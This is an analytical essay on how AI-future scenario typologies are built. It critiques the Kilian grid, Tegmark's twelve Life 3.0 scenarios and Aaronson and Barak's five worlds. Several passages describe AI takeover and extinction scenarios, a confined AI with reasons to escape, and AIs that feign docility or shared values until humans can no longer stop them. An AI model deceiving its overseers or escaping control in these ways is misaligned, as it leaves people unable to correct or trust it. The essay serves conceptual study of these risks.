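The largest and oldest of these grids is in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, by Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) of the US National Intelligence University. The paper divides the future of AI into 14 dimensions, such as who develops it first, how abruptly it improves and how strong international governance is. Each dimension has three or four possible values, called conditions. The paper gives the total number of conditions as 47, but its calculation, table of ratings and appendix all contain 46. The reported number of combinations, 15,116,544, is correct for 46 conditions, because four dimensions have four conditions and ten have three (4⁴ × 3¹⁰).

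Striking out a single pair on a grid of this size removes between 945,000 and 1.7 million combinations. The consistency check should therefore be the most important step, but it seems to have done little. Kilian and colleagues give only one example of an inconsistent pair, a condition matched with itself. They report 1,120 pairs after the check, but conditions from different dimensions can form only 981. Counting the three "superintelligence scenarios" defined in the appendix as a fifteenth dimension raises that number to 1,119. If that explains the reported figure, the check removed almost nothing except pairs within the same dimension.

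Kilian and colleagues relied mainly on surveys of AI researchers, risk analysts and members of online forums on AI alignment. They received 42 completed surveys on the impact of each condition and 79 on its likelihood. Respondents gave the highest average impact score, 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1, to a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from human level to superintelligence within minutes, hours or days. Its likelihood score was only 0.45.

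Kilian and colleagues told respondents to rate each condition independently, so a score of 0.45 doesn't mean a 45% chance, although the paper often writes the scores as percentages. For example, on the question of when advanced AI would arrive, "under 20 years" scored 0.42, "20 to 40 years" 0.66 and "over 40 years" 0.43. These can't be the probabilities of three separate outcomes, because they add up to 151%. The first two periods overlap slightly, since the first is defined as ending in 2040 and the second as beginning in 2035, but that overlap is unlikely to explain the extra 51 percentage points.

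Dividing each score by 1.51 would make the total 100% and give 28%, 44% and 28%. This would be valid only if respondents used 0.66 to mean one and a half times as likely as 0.43. They may have meant "fairly likely" by 0.66 and "perhaps" by 0.43. The scores do support a ranking, with 20 to 40 years rated most likely in 2022.

Combining conditions makes the problem worse. Kilian and colleagues score a pair by averaging its two likelihoods. Human-level AI scored 0.51 and a competitive takeoff, in which governments and companies race for it, scored 0.55, so the pair gets 0.53. If these were probabilities, the chance of both happening couldn't exceed 51%, because two events together can't be more likely than either one alone. If the two were also independent, the chance would be about 28%.

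An average also doesn't reflect whether two conditions are compatible. An AI arms race scored 0.67, and strong international governance, with inspections for countries that refuse to sign safety agreements, scored 0.43. Together they average 0.55, which ranks the pair above human-level AI with a competitive takeoff. Kilian and colleagues looked for connections by correlating the ratings of different conditions, but people who rate two conditions highly don't necessarily believe that either makes the other more likely.

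Finally, the k-means algorithm sorted the pairs into clusters with similar scores. The user chooses the number of clusters, and the published set has four scenarios. This method groups conditions that are about equally likely and important, whether or not they are compatible. Kilian and colleagues then wrote a story for each cluster and acknowledged that some of the conditions are "less intuitive". In one scenario, for example, safety standards and governance are fairly good even though technology giants and rival blocs are competing for dominance.

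The four scenarios run from low impact to high:

- In Balancing Act, countries turn inward, progress slows and advanced AI arrives after about 2062.
- In Accelerating Change, competing blocs and corporate monopolies develop AI faster than institutions can adapt.
- In Shadow Intelligent Networks, general abilities emerge from many simpler AI systems that communicate with one another.
- In Emergence, a secret programme in an Asian country achieves a fast takeoff before 2042, in the middle of an arms race.

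Emergence is the only scenario of the four that clearly matches the classic story of a sudden superintelligence, and the study rates it the least likely and the most consequential. The four scenarios are varied but readable. The 15 million combinations add little to their authority, because the survey scores, the number of clusters and the writers' choices shaped them almost entirely.

### Where judgement comes back in

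| Project | Factors in the grid | Combinations | Published scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| GO-Science, first edition | 5 | 32 | 5 |
| Centre for Future Generations | 9 | 512 | 5, with two endings each |
| Kilian and colleagues | 14 | 15,116,544 | 4 |

The number of published scenarios depends on how many stories a busy person will read, and hardly at all on the size of the grid. A team that adds factors to be more thorough therefore has to discard a larger share of the scenarios it generates, and it usually makes most of those cuts by judgement.

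The teams also made important decisions about which uncertainties to include before they formed any combinations. The second British edition gives labour displacement its own axis, while the Centre considered job losses and dropped them, and Kilian and colleagues have no dimension for them. Each choice is defensible for its purpose, but a trade union preparing for mass unemployment would learn a good deal from the British set and little from the other two, however carefully the teams had checked pairs.

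"Inconsistent" is also a loose term. The Centre excluded worlds that its team thought contradictory, unrealistic or less useful to policymakers, but only a contradiction is a reason to say that a world can't happen. A team could label each excluded pair with the reason for excluding it, so that readers would know which exclusions to take as claims about the future. Two groups could also choose exclusions separately and compare their results. If they disagreed about many pairs, the remaining worlds would mostly reflect who made the choices.

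The final cut is the hardest to check, because it usually rests on a vote or a discussion about which stories are most distinct. GO-Science could make its cut much easier to assess by listing the eight coherent combinations rejected in the vote alongside the five chosen. Readers could then write a story for any of the eight they cared about.

Even a careful record can be lost once a scenario set is in circulation. The public summary of the Centre's scenarios describes them as resting on two variables. Two may well be enough to tell five finished stories apart, provided at least one has more than two values, and they are much easier to remember than nine. But anyone who knows the set only from this summary will take it for an ordinary matrix and won't learn that it deliberately leaves out harmless open-weight models.

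## Max Tegmark's twelve scenarios

Tegmark (2017) collected the twelve scenarios in *Life 3.0* from science fiction, futurists and AI researchers, rather than generating them by crossing factors. He chose them to span the range of possibilities and says the list isn't complete.

Tegmark wanted to start a conversation about goals. Before presenting the scenarios, he asks readers seven questions, including whether they want superintelligence to exist, whether humans or machines should be in control, and whether AIs should be conscious. Afterwards, he asks them to check whether they have changed their minds. He thinks it is a mistake to ask only what will happen, as if an alien fleet were on its way and people had no say.

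He ends the chapter by sorting the twelve into three groups. Superintelligence coexists peacefully with humans, or something prevents it, or humanity dies out.

### Worlds shared with a superintelligence

In Libertarian Utopia, many superintelligent AIs compete and cooperate under a single rule, the protection of private property. They own most of the machine zones, which contain factories and computers but no biological life. In the mixed zones, AIs live among humans, cyborgs (people with machine parts) and uploads (human minds running as software). Residents of the human-only zones ban machines of human-level intelligence or above and live much as people do now, but with less poverty and disease.

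Land is the only thing humans own that the AIs want to buy, so most landowners in the mixed zones sold a little of it in return for a permanent basic income for themselves and their descendants. A family without land has nothing to sell, which may be how some people end up in squalor or indentured servitude. Tegmark's main objection to this world is that it permits such preventable suffering, and that a sadist could legally torture an uploaded copy of his enemy.

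Tegmark also doubts that the AIs would keep respecting the property of beings they don't need. The futurist Ray Kurzweil suggested that they would respect humans for having created them. Tegmark replies that humans owe their existence to their DNA and still use birth control. A better argument might be that seizing human land would weaken the property rules the AIs need among themselves. But European settlers in America respected one another's deeds while taking Native American land, so the AIs might likewise respect only one another's property.

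In the Benevolent Dictator scenario, a single superintelligence rules, ends poverty and disease, and divides the Earth into sectors for different tastes, including a knowledge sector, a party sector and several religious ones. Everyone wears a device through which the AI can watch, sedate or kill them. The AI forbids people everywhere to harm one another, make weapons or build a rival to it. It also enforces each sector's local rules, although someone who breaks one can usually leave the sector forever instead of accepting the punishment. Most people approve of this arrangement. However, they can't shape their own society, and many come to find their lives pleasant but pointless because the AI has already solved any problem they might work on.

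The AI in Protector God also wants people to be happy, but it hides and helps them in ways that look like luck. Tegmark suggests that in the 1930s it might have arranged for Hitler to die of a stroke. It could also give someone the idea for a useful invention while they sleep. To stay hidden, it has to let some preventable suffering happen. Tegmark compares this to the British codebreakers of the Second World War, who knew of German submarine attacks in advance but prevented only some of them, because stopping them all would have revealed that the codes were broken. People also get less advanced technology than they would from a benevolent dictator, since they have to be able to understand and reinvent it.

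The inhabitants of this world would have trouble classifying it, because the AI would keep them from finding evidence that it existed. Anyone who doubted its existence would place their world among those without a superintelligence.

In Enslaved God, humans control a confined AI and live off its inventions. This scenario is the closest match to the rich country in the opening example, and Tegmark thinks some AI researchers aim for it by default. It could be anything from a global utopia to a regime whose rulers use other people as gladiators. Even well-meaning controllers would have to worry about their successors, whose goals might become terrible within a few generations. A lasting government would need to avoid both a single corruptible leader and paralysis by committee, and its goals would have to change somewhat, but not too much. Tegmark notes that most organisations fall apart within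 decades, and that only the Catholic Church has survived for two millennia.

In this world, controllers who fear a breakout can use only the inventions they understand and can build themselves, so they get less from a captive AI than they would from a free one with good intentions.

The AI may suffer too. If it is conscious, it could face an eternity in solitary confinement, taking orders from inferior minds. To prevent this, designers might build an AI that has no emotions, enjoys serving, or has no conscious experience at all. They might also let the AI use most of its computing power to create a virtual world for its own enjoyment, but then it would have a reason to break out and get more computers. But if an unconscious AI escaped and killed everyone, nobody would be left to experience anything, which Tegmark considers arguably the worst outcome imaginable.

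If designers could reliably build an AI that enjoyed serving, they would have little need to confine it. Tegmark does not list a separate scenario for such an AI, although it is what many people mean by an aligned AI.

In Zookeeper, an all-powerful AI keeps some humans for roughly the same reason people keep pandas. The humans have food, safety and enough amusement to make them interesting to watch, but they sometimes lament their fate. Tegmark expects their lives to be less fulfilling than they could be, because zoos are designed to please visitors more than pandas. He says this world could also arise if people instructed an AI to keep at least a billion humans safe and happy, and it housed them in a giant complex with virtual reality and recreational drugs while using the rest of the Earth for other purposes.

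Tegmark attributes the coexistence in this world to "friendly AI". According to a reader's notes on *Life 3.0* at sive.rs, he defines the term as a superintelligence whose goals are aligned with ours. This definition excludes an AI that keeps people as curiosities.

### Worlds that hold superintelligence back

Egalitarian Utopia comes from Marshall Brain's 2003 novel *Manna*. Humans govern themselves and live peacefully with cyborgs and uploads. Robots make whatever people ask for, using designs that anyone may copy, and recycle the materials when the object is no longer wanted. Tegmark calls this the abolition of property, but the government still pays everyone a monthly income to spend on goods and rent, which rations resources so that nobody can hoard. Willing citizens connect their brains to a network called Vertebrane, whose computers can briefly disable the muscles of anyone who seems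 about to commit a crime.

Tegmark raises two objections. The robots do nearly all the work and appear rather intelligent, yet people treat them as slaves. The arrangement also looks unstable, because somebody may eventually build a superintelligence, and *Manna* never explains why nobody has. Tegmark's closing summary attributes this to a lack of incentives, but he also says people in this world invent more than people do today because they work from curiosity and for the admiration of their peers. Either motive could lead a researcher to build a superintelligence.

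His remedy is a Gatekeeper, a superintelligence whose only goal is to prevent anyone from building another, while interfering as little as possible. It might begin by spreading ideas that praise human self-determination. If researchers persisted, it could distract them and eventually erase their progress from their computers and memories. Humans decide everything else, but they permanently lose whatever a helpful superintelligence could have invented for them, and the Gatekeeper won't stop them from causing great suffering or even going extinct.

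In the 1984 scenario, a global surveillance state bans research toward superintelligence. Nobody in particular runs the state. People keep one another in check, and no one can change the rules, so it lasts for millennia. Its citizens get none of the benefits of superintelligence, but most don't mind because the state has deleted the idea from the records. The few freethinkers survive only by keeping quiet.

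Tegmark believes that only a worldwide totalitarian state could make people give up technology on a broad scale. If only some countries gave it up, the others would grow rich and strong enough to take over. His example is the First Opium War, in which Britain defeated China, which had invented gunpowder but fallen behind in firearms. The argument works better for guns than for superintelligence, because a country can control the guns it makes and so gains power by breaking a ban. A government that expected its superintelligence to escape would have much less reason to build one. If every government capable of building one shared that fear, a ban might survive with ordinary inspections.

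Conn's short summary of Reversion mentions a pre-technological society in the style of the Amish, but not how people get there. In Tegmark's story, a small team takes over the world with the help of a superintelligent AI called Prometheus. An engineered pandemic, which the authorities blame on terrorists, kills everyone who knows any science and leaves about 100 million people, a little over 1% of the 2017 population. Robots demolish the cities, teach the survivors medieval farming, and then dismantle one another. The last few robots are destroyed with Prometheus in a nuclear explosion. This gives humanity more than a thousand years without AI. Tegmark objects that it can't last, because people will either reinvent technology or die in a natural disaster, such as an asteroid impact, that they no longer have the means to prevent.

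### Worlds without humans

In Conquerors, one or more AIs kill everybody because they consider humans a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources. Tegmark suggests that people might not foresee the method, just as elephants 100,000 years ago could not have foreseen bullets or the ivory trade. The AIs might then build a civilisation that humans would have admired. Their only goal might instead be to make paper clips, an example that Bostrom made deliberately silly to show that a very intelligent machine can have any goal. Extinction would also prevent all future human lives, perhaps over billions of years.

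In the Descendants scenario, AIs replace humans more gently. They offer everyone a robot child who learns from its parents and adopts their values, while a global one-child policy shrinks the human population. If the policy allows each couple one human child, each generation will be half the size of the one before, and a population of eight billion will die out in about 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years. The last generations feel like proud parents and consider themselves the luckiest people who ever lived. Tegmark's main worry is that the robots might only be pretending to share human values, and might be waiting for the last human to die before pursuing some other goal, such as making paper clips.

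In the Self-Destruction scenario, humans drive themselves extinct before they build a superintelligence. Tegmark considers nuclear war, engineered germs, and swarms of small drones that kill anyone without the right identity tag. If the risk of an accidental nuclear war stays at 0.1% a year, the chance of at least one within 10,000 years is about 99.995% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). Tegmark thinks the actual annual risk is probably higher. A nuclear war might not cause extinction, however, and he acknowledges that most scientists guess some people would survive.

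Four of the twelve worlds therefore contain no superintelligence: Egalitarian Utopia, 1984, Reversion and Self-Destruction. In all but Reversion, nobody ever builds one, so there is no aftermath. In Tegmark's telling, Reversion does take place after superintelligence, but the people responsible have destroyed the evidence. The other three still belong in a conversation about what people want, since some people don't want superintelligence.

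### The grid behind the list

Tegmark also tabulates the twelve scenarios by six yes-or-no questions, which produces a grid like those in the previous section. The questions are whether superintelligence exists, whether humans exist, whether humans are in control, whether they are safe, whether they are happy, and whether anything conscious exists.

Six yes-or-no questions give 64 (2⁶) combinations, most of them contradictory. If there are no humans, none can be in control, safe or happy, so only the questions about superintelligence and consciousness remain, giving four combinations. If there are humans, something conscious exists, so the other four questions give 16 combinations, for a total of 20. All 44 exclusions follow from the meanings of the words, whereas the Centre for Future Generations based some of its exclusions on what policymakers would find useful.

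Placing the scenarios takes more judgement. In the table below, humans are in control if people rather than machines make society's main decisions, although "control" can have several other meanings. Humans are safe if obedient people can count on protection from violence and disaster, and happy if most people are happy. A scenario appears more than once if Tegmark leaves an answer open.

| Humans | With superintelligence | Without superintelligence |
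|---|---|---|
| In control, safe, happy | Enslaved God, Gatekeeper | Egalitarian Utopia, 1984 |
| In control, safe, unhappy | Enslaved God, Gatekeeper | 1984 |
| In control, unsafe, happy | Enslaved God, Gatekeeper | Reversion |
| In control, unsafe, unhappy | Enslaved God, Gatekeeper | Reversion |
| Not in control, safe, happy | Benevolent Dictator, Protector God | *empty* |
| Not in control, safe, unhappy | Zookeeper | *empty* |
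| Not in control, unsafe, happy | Libertarian Utopia | *empty* |
| Not in control, unsafe, unhappy | Libertarian Utopia | *empty* |
| Extinct, something else is conscious | Conquerors, Descendants | Self-Destruction |
| Extinct, nothing is conscious | Conquerors, Descendants | Self-Destruction |

(Self-Destruction appears twice because a virus that killed only humans would leave conscious animals behind.)

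In all four empty cells, people have lost control without any superintelligence. For example, Tegmark's list includes no scenario in which thousands of AI systems, none smarter than a capable civil servant, run the banks, courts and power stations, and nobody can switch them off without causing a famine. You could argue that 1984 belongs in this part of the table because nobody there can change the rules, but humans enforce those rules.

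Eight of the 16 occupied cells hold two scenarios. Enslaved God and Gatekeeper share four of them, even though people in Enslaved God have the most powerful technology ever made and people in Gatekeeper can never have it. They overlap because none of the six questions is about what the AI does. A contented version of 1984 shares a cell with Egalitarian Utopia because none of the questions is about freedom. Zookeeper is the only scenario that fits exactly one cell and doesn't share it.

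The questions also don't cover how many superintelligences there are, and the list has no scenario for a government that wants to plan for a world where both the United States and China have obedient ones. Tegmark briefly considers a world in which rival groups of humans each hold a captive AI. He sets it aside as unstable, because the group with the stronger AI would be tempted to strike first, and a losing group might cut corners and let its AI escape. He may be right, but nuclear powers have faced similar temptations since 1949, and none has yet launched a nuclear first strike on another.

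In the review *Prometheus Wired*, Impett also complains that the book contains more about the structure of the Milky Way than about how machine learning works, let alone its role in global capitalism. Tegmark does address economics, since property is central to two of the twelve scenarios. But he doesn't specify whether a company or a government owns the captive god, and the owner's identity would matter a great deal to everyone who had to buy its inventions.

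### Facts and feelings

Tegmark remarks that, over billions of years, the Conquerors and Descendants scenarios differ only in how the AIs treat the last humans and in what those humans believe. This is more than a difference in feelings, because the last humans are murdered in Conquerors and die of old age in Descendants. The names also obscure whether the AIs' goals are any good by human standards, which is a separate factual question. Combining how the last humans are treated with whether the AIs' goals are good gives four possible worlds.

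| | Goals humans would admire | Goals humans would find worthless |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs kill the humans** | Conquerors who build a worthy civilisation | Conquerors who make paper clips |
| **Humans die out peacefully** | Descendants who are sincere | Descendants who were pretending |

Tegmark mentions all four possibilities but gives them only two names. Someone who cares mostly about the far future would group these worlds by column, and might prefer the worthy conquerors to the insincere descendants, while someone who cares mostly about the people alive at the time would group them by row. The humans in the bottom row could not reliably tell which column they were in.

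Each of the four could be divided again. A longer list, *60+ Possible Futures*, has separate entries for an AI that kills everyone and consciously enjoys its paper clips, and for one that kills everyone but experiences nothing. Tegmark's Conquerors scenario covers both, although he thinks consciousness is what gives the universe meaning.

Benevolent Dictator and Zookeeper are also similar. Tegmark describes the dictator's Earth as a "highly enriched zoo environment". In both scenarios, an all-powerful AI keeps people safe, and they can't overrule it. The two scenarios differ in the grid only in whether people are happy.

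A typology may classify scenarios by how people feel, but a superintelligence could change how they feel very easily. If the zookeeper put a drug in the water and nobody lamented any more, the zoo would fall into the same cell as the benevolent dictator scenario, yet few people would accept that the two worlds were now the same. Tegmark's dictator works from a subtle definition of human flourishing and deliberately doesn't put everyone on a morphine drip, while the zookeeper keeps people for its own amusement or because it has followed a badly written instruction. Asking what the AI is trying to do for people would separate the two worlds better than asking whether people are happy, though it would be harder to answer from inside either world.

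### What readers chose

*Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) gives the answers of the first 14,866 people to take a poll on the Future of Life Institute's website. They said which of the twelve scenarios they preferred, whether they wanted superintelligence, and who should be in control if it arrives. SuperSummary's study guide, *Chapter 5 Summary & Analysis*, reports that Egalitarian Utopia was the most popular scenario but gives no percentage.

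The respondents were self-selected, and many had presumably read the book or followed the institute's work. Their answers are therefore weak evidence of what the general public wants, and recruiting more people in the same way wouldn't help. The scenarios' names may also have influenced the answers. Two of the twelve have "utopia" in their titles, and a third, "1984", shares its title with Orwell's novel about a dictatorship. GO-Science tells planners to avoid such labels.

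Tegmark also expects the winning scenario to turn into one of the others. People who voted for it may have wanted a world without superintelligence, or they may have wanted free goods and a basic income, which some of the worlds with a superintelligence could also provide. A pollster could tell these voters apart by asking them to choose between 1984, which has neither superintelligence nor luxury, and Benevolent Dictator, which has both.

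Tegmark's friends and colleagues reached no consensus either. People who liked a scenario usually found something in it that bothered them, and he took this as a reason to continue the conversation. Others have since presented the scenarios as something closer to findings. Blaze Media's *MIT’s AI future scenarios range from ‘Star Trek’ utopia to human extinction* (2026) describes twelve futures, apparently Tegmark's, as outcomes "identified" by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where he teaches physics.

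## Aaronson and Barak's five worlds of AI

In April 2023 Aaronson and Barak wrote an essay describing five worlds of AI, each with a whimsical name. Complexity theory, the study of how much computing a problem requires, already had an essay like this, and they complained, only half seriously, that AI was thirty years behind because it had none.

### The model from complexity theory

The original essay, Impagliazzo's *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (1995), concerns problems like sudoku, where anyone can check a finished answer quickly but finding one may take a very long time. NP is the class of problems whose answers computers can check quickly, and P is the class of problems they can solve quickly. Nobody knows whether the two classes are the same. Impagliazzo's worlds differ in how hard NP problems are and in whether people can use the hard ones to keep secrets.

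- In Algorithmica, computers can solve every NP problem quickly, so P = NP.
- In Heuristica, hard cases exist, but finding one is so difficult that computers can solve nearly all the cases they meet.
- In Pessiland, people can easily produce hard problems, but nobody can produce a hard problem together with its answer.
- In Minicrypt, people can do that too, which makes digital signatures possible, but two strangers can't agree on a secret while others listen.
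- In Cryptomania, strangers can agree on a secret in public.

Impagliazzo illustrates his five worlds with a schoolteacher, Professor Grouse, who wants to humiliate the young mathematician Gauss in front of the class. In Algorithmica, Gauss can solve any problem whose answer Grouse could demonstrate. In Pessiland, Grouse can pose problems that Gauss can't solve, but Grouse can't solve them either. In Minicrypt, Grouse can pose problems that he can solve and Gauss can't. In Cryptomania, Grouse and a favourite pupil can choose such a problem by talking in front of Gauss, and both will know the answer.

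Four yes-or-no questions separate the worlds: whether any NP problems are hard, whether some are hard on average, whether anyone can make a hard problem with a known answer, and whether strangers can agree on a secret in public. A yes to any question implies a yes to all the earlier ones, so only five of the 16 combinations are possible.

The consequences can also be proved. In the lecture notes *Impagliazzo's Five Worlds*, Andrews (2011) shows in a few lines why Algorithmica has no cryptography of the usual kind. Such a code needs a function *f* that is easy to compute but hard to undo. An eavesdropper who has the output *y* can easily check whether a guess *x* satisfies *f*(*x*) = *y*, so finding such an *x* is an NP problem. In Algorithmica she can solve it quickly and break the code.

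Impagliazzo's claim that the five worlds cover every case is informal. He sets aside possibilities such as an algorithm that takes *n*¹⁰⁰ steps for a problem of size *n*. Theorists would call it fast, yet it would need 10¹⁰⁰ steps for a problem of size 10. He also ignores algorithms that are fast only for some problem sizes, which could move us back and forth between worlds as technology advanced. According to the blog post *Impagliazzo's Five Worlds* (2004), most computer scientists would guess that we live in Minicrypt or Cryptomania.

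### The decision tree

Aaronson and Barak arranged their worlds as a tree with three questions. The first is whether AI fizzles, and if it does, the tree stops there. If it doesn't, the second question is whether civilisation recognizably continues. Either way, the third is whether the result is good or bad, which makes five worlds in total. Aaronson used the tree again in a 2024 talk, *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*.

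In AI-Fizzle, progress in AI stalls. Aaronson and Barak compare it to nuclear power, which excited people at first but has not fulfilled most of its promise. The cost of data and computing might rise so steeply that humans remain cheaper and more reliable for most jobs, or governments might stop AI for political reasons. The scenario is defined as a disappointment "relative to current expectations", which is awkward to apply later because those expectations date from April 2023. A glossary entry on the forum LessWrong uses a more stable threshold, under which AI's overall effect stays smaller than that of the industrial or computer revolution. But the entry counts every future in which people never create such transformative AI, so a nuclear war that ended AI research would also be a fizzle.

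If AI passes that threshold and civilisation remains recognizable, the good outcome is Futurama. AI does much of the work of human experts at a small fraction of the cost, sometimes better than any human, but people still use it as a tool and hardly anyone thinks it is conscious. It helps reduce poverty, and most accidents are due to human negligence or malice. In AI-Dystopia, governments and companies use similar machines for surveillance, huge numbers of people lose their jobs, and a tiny elite gets rich. People also lose an old protection against tyranny, the ability of soldiers and officials to refuse orders.

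On the other branch, AI improves itself and no longer needs data, hardware or energy from humans. Aaronson and Barak compare such an AI to an alien civilisation. In Singularia, the AIs act like benevolent gods and give people unlimited abundance. In Paperclipalypse, they wipe humanity out because they are hostile or indifferent. AIs that aren't yet strong enough to do this pretend to be docile tools, so people in the early years of Paperclipalypse would think they were living in Futurama.

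In the discussion under the post, Barak suggested using changes in world GDP to distinguish a fizzle from the two middle worlds, and the middle worlds from the two extreme ones. Growth figures might be enough to make both distinctions, but they wouldn't show whether the outcome is good or warn of AIs that were pretending. Such a measure could also help Metaculus score its question on the five worlds, if the site outlasts civilisation in its recognizable form, a condition Barak raised as a joke.

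### What each world implies for regulation

| World | What regulators should do |
|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | Little, because regulation isn't very important |
| Futurama and AI-Dystopia | Use antitrust and open-science rules to spread power, require trials before mass release, as with drugs, and strengthen defences against misuse |
| Singularia | Nothing, except perhaps speed AI up |
| Paperclipalypse | Shut everything down worldwide by military force, since anything milder is probably futile |

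The advice for the two middle worlds makes sense because Aaronson and Barak treat the outcome there as something policy can change, whereas they treat the extreme worlds as given. A government that expects self-improving AI can't act on the advice for either extreme because it doesn't know whether the AI will be benevolent or deadly. It needs rules that make the benevolent outcome more likely, but the table doesn't include any.

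Aaronson and Barak suggest focusing on the other scenarios no matter how likely Paperclipalypse is, because ordinary regulation could delay it by only a few years. A reader called Bruno objected that a few years would be a huge gain, as they are for a patient with a terminal illness. Three years for eight billion people is 24 billion years of life.

The rules recommended for the middle worlds might also be disastrous in the extreme ones. Another reader, Jisk, argued that antitrust and open-science rules would produce several developers with nearly equal technology, who would race one another and skimp on safety checks. Aaronson agreed that different expectations about AI can justify opposite rules. Since experts disagree about what to expect, he wanted the world to regulate slowly and cautiously. But that approach suits the milder worlds better, because people there have time to correct mistakes.

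### Cyborgs and mixed blessings

The physicist John Preskill asked where a world in which everybody becomes a cyborg would fit. Aaronson named it "Cyborgia" and answered that it was probably part of Singularia, AI-Dystopia or Futurama, depending on whether you regard such a life as heaven, hell or neither. This makes the classification a matter of taste, but Singularia and Futurama are supposed to differ in whether civilisation recognizably continues, which is a question of fact. Two people can agree about that even if only one of them would enjoy being a cyborg.

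A reader called Malcolm S missed a world like the one in *The Age of Em* by the economist Robin Hanson, where copies of human minds run the economy. Change there is fast and enormous, but people would disagree about whether it was for the better. Aaronson pointed out that he and Barak had already allowed for a future that is Futurama to some and AI-Dystopia to others. Malcolm S replied that this covers only moderate change, and plotted the worlds by how much changes and how good the change is. His plot looks roughly like this:

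| | Bad | Mixed | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Little change** | | AI-Fizzle | |
| **Moderate change** | AI-Dystopia | *disputed* | Futurama |
| **Enormous change** | Paperclipalypse | *empty* | Singularia |

He thinks Hanson would consider the empty cell far more likely than the cells on either side. The cell is empty because the worlds at the end of that branch are so extreme. Hardly anyone would call extinction partly good, but many enormous changes would fall short of both extinction and paradise.

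### Good for whom?

Isaac Grosof objected to using AIs' treatment of humans to distinguish Singularia from Paperclipalypse. Grosof feels no special tie to the human species, and would ask whether any beings, human or not, lead interesting and joyful lives. On that test, Tegmark's conquerors belong in Singularia if they murder everyone and then build an admirable civilisation. Many readers would not call that outcome a utopia, but the tree doesn't specify whom the outcome has to be good for. Asking separately whether humans survive and whether anyone flourishes would let people with Grosof's values use the same categories as everyone else.

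Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligence would kill everybody, objected to the description of Paperclipalypse, in which Aaronson and Barak wrote that the AI in the usual version has a strong but oddly specific goal, such as making paper clips. Yudkowsky replied that the goal needn't be specific or even single. An AI might have thousands of desires, 90% easy to satisfy and 10% that require using up all the nearby galaxies. If none of them includes happy humans, the result is the same. He compared people who take comfort in the oddity of paper clips to a dog in a burning house who reasons that the fire probably won't come from exactly 12.7 degrees north.

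Barak answered that the post had presented the single goal only as the standard depiction. He added that a thousand strong goals are basically the same as one, and that he doubted AIs would have any goal so extreme. In his view, humanity can't name a single goal that would require all the galaxies, and people have learned to conserve other species. He also argued that an intelligent machine would be uncertain about the distant future, so it would have reason to keep humans in case they proved useful.

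Yudkowsky is a counterexample to Barak's claim about humanity, since he had just written that he would like to fill every available galaxy with happy, intelligent life. The argument about conservation is better, but a reader called Paul pointed out that an AI could keep the option of having humans by storing DNA or running a small zoo, which would be safer for it than leaving humans free to build a rival. Uncertainty might therefore lead an AI to preserve the human species but not human freedom.

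Aaronson and Barak's Paperclipalypse category already includes the AI Yudkowsky describes, because it covers any AI whose indifference causes human extinction. His complaint is still important for estimating probabilities, because a reader who takes the strange goal as part of the definition will think Paperclipalypse requires a strange mistake and will probably underestimate its likelihood.

### Sorting by outcome

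Daniel Paleka criticized the whole tree. He argued that Aaronson and Barak sorted worlds by how they turn out and then illustrated each category with an extreme example, which makes the categories seem well separated. But one person's decision could put two nearly identical worlds in different categories. For example, the same laboratory might train the same self-improving system in both worlds, but an engineer in only one of them delays its release to run another test. One world could then become Singularia and the other Paperclipalypse, although nobody could have told them apart before that decision. Paleka concluded that the categories do not help with decisions.

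Neither author replied to him, but Aaronson conceded part of the point when he told another reader that the worlds lie on a continuum. In his view, Futurama turns into Singularia if you push it far enough, and AI-Dystopia turns into Paperclipalypse in the same way.

A typology can reasonably sort cases by outcome. Doctors distinguish patients who recovered from patients who died, although the two groups may have been very similar on admission. But a guide to treatment shouldn't sort patients this way, because the doctor has to choose a treatment before she knows the outcome. Paleka's criticism therefore most weakens the advice on regulation, where Aaronson and Barak tell governments what to do in worlds that people can identify only in hindsight.

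### An obedient superintelligence

The country in the opening example has no obvious place on this tree, because the second question combines how much civilisation changes with who is in charge. Separating the two gives four cases. If the government's obedient superintelligence has transformed civilisation, the country belongs in the lower left cell, which is empty.

| | AI follows human orders | AI acts on its own |
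|---|---|---|
| **Change like the industrial revolution** | Futurama, AI-Dystopia | *empty* |
| **Civilisation transformed** | *empty* | Singularia, Paperclipalypse |

Tegmark's list also has no scenario for the upper empty cell, where people lose control to machines that aren't superintelligent. A reader called MyName proposed one, "Autocapitalism", in which AI agents start and run companies. They pursue income more ruthlessly than human managers do, and if a company breaks the law, there is nobody to send to prison.

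Barak's essay *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025) later described the other case missing from the tree. He believes researchers can build AIs of any level of intelligence that follow both the words and the intent of their instructions and report truthfully on what they do. These AIs wouldn't need to love humanity. He calls intelligence and obedience "independent qualities", and expects such "superintelligent tools" to make up most of the world's total intelligence for the first years or decades after AGI.

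Barak may be too optimistic. He says he believes this kind of alignment is achievable but doesn't defend that belief in the essay, and Aaronson has described him as a colleague working on alignment at OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in whether it is achievable. A commenter on *Machines of Faithful Obedience* wanted a robust, widely accepted solution before anyone deploys AIs that could cause huge problems by conspiring against people, but didn't expect one in time. *What Success Might Look Like*, which also imagines a human in charge of a vastly more intelligent machine, assumes that people have solved the technical and political problems.

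Aaronson's continuum offers a possible defence of the tree, since an obedient superintelligence could count as a very extreme Futurama. But that label hides a difference that would matter to people living there, because an obedient machine does what its owner wants, while benevolent gods do what they think is good for people. A coup could also give the machine a new owner overnight.

Barak worries about this too. He points out that governments would be unlikely to deploy an AI that behaved like Edward Snowden, who leaked details of mass surveillance, or Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who disregarded a false warning of a nuclear attack. He proposes keeping humans involved in high-stakes decisions and making government AIs obey the constitution and other laws before any official. An AI that put the law first would have to refuse unlawful orders, so its safety would depend partly on limits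 to its obedience.

The world missing from the tree thus combines the technical power of Singularia with the political dangers of AI-Dystopia. A government preparing for it would need to consider both checks on officials and how machines acquire their goals, two subjects that the tree puts on separate branches.

### How far the analogy goes

Impagliazzo's readers can start from an assumption and derive what follows. Aaronson and Barak's can't derive whether they will get Futurama or AI-Dystopia.

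Impagliazzo also doesn't use good and bad to define his worlds. He concludes that Pessiland is the worst of all possible worlds because its inhabitants can neither solve their hard problems nor use them to protect secrets. Somebody who disliked secrets could reject that conclusion and still keep the category. The AI scheme separates its worlds partly by whether they are good or bad, so anyone who rejects that judgement has to sort them again.

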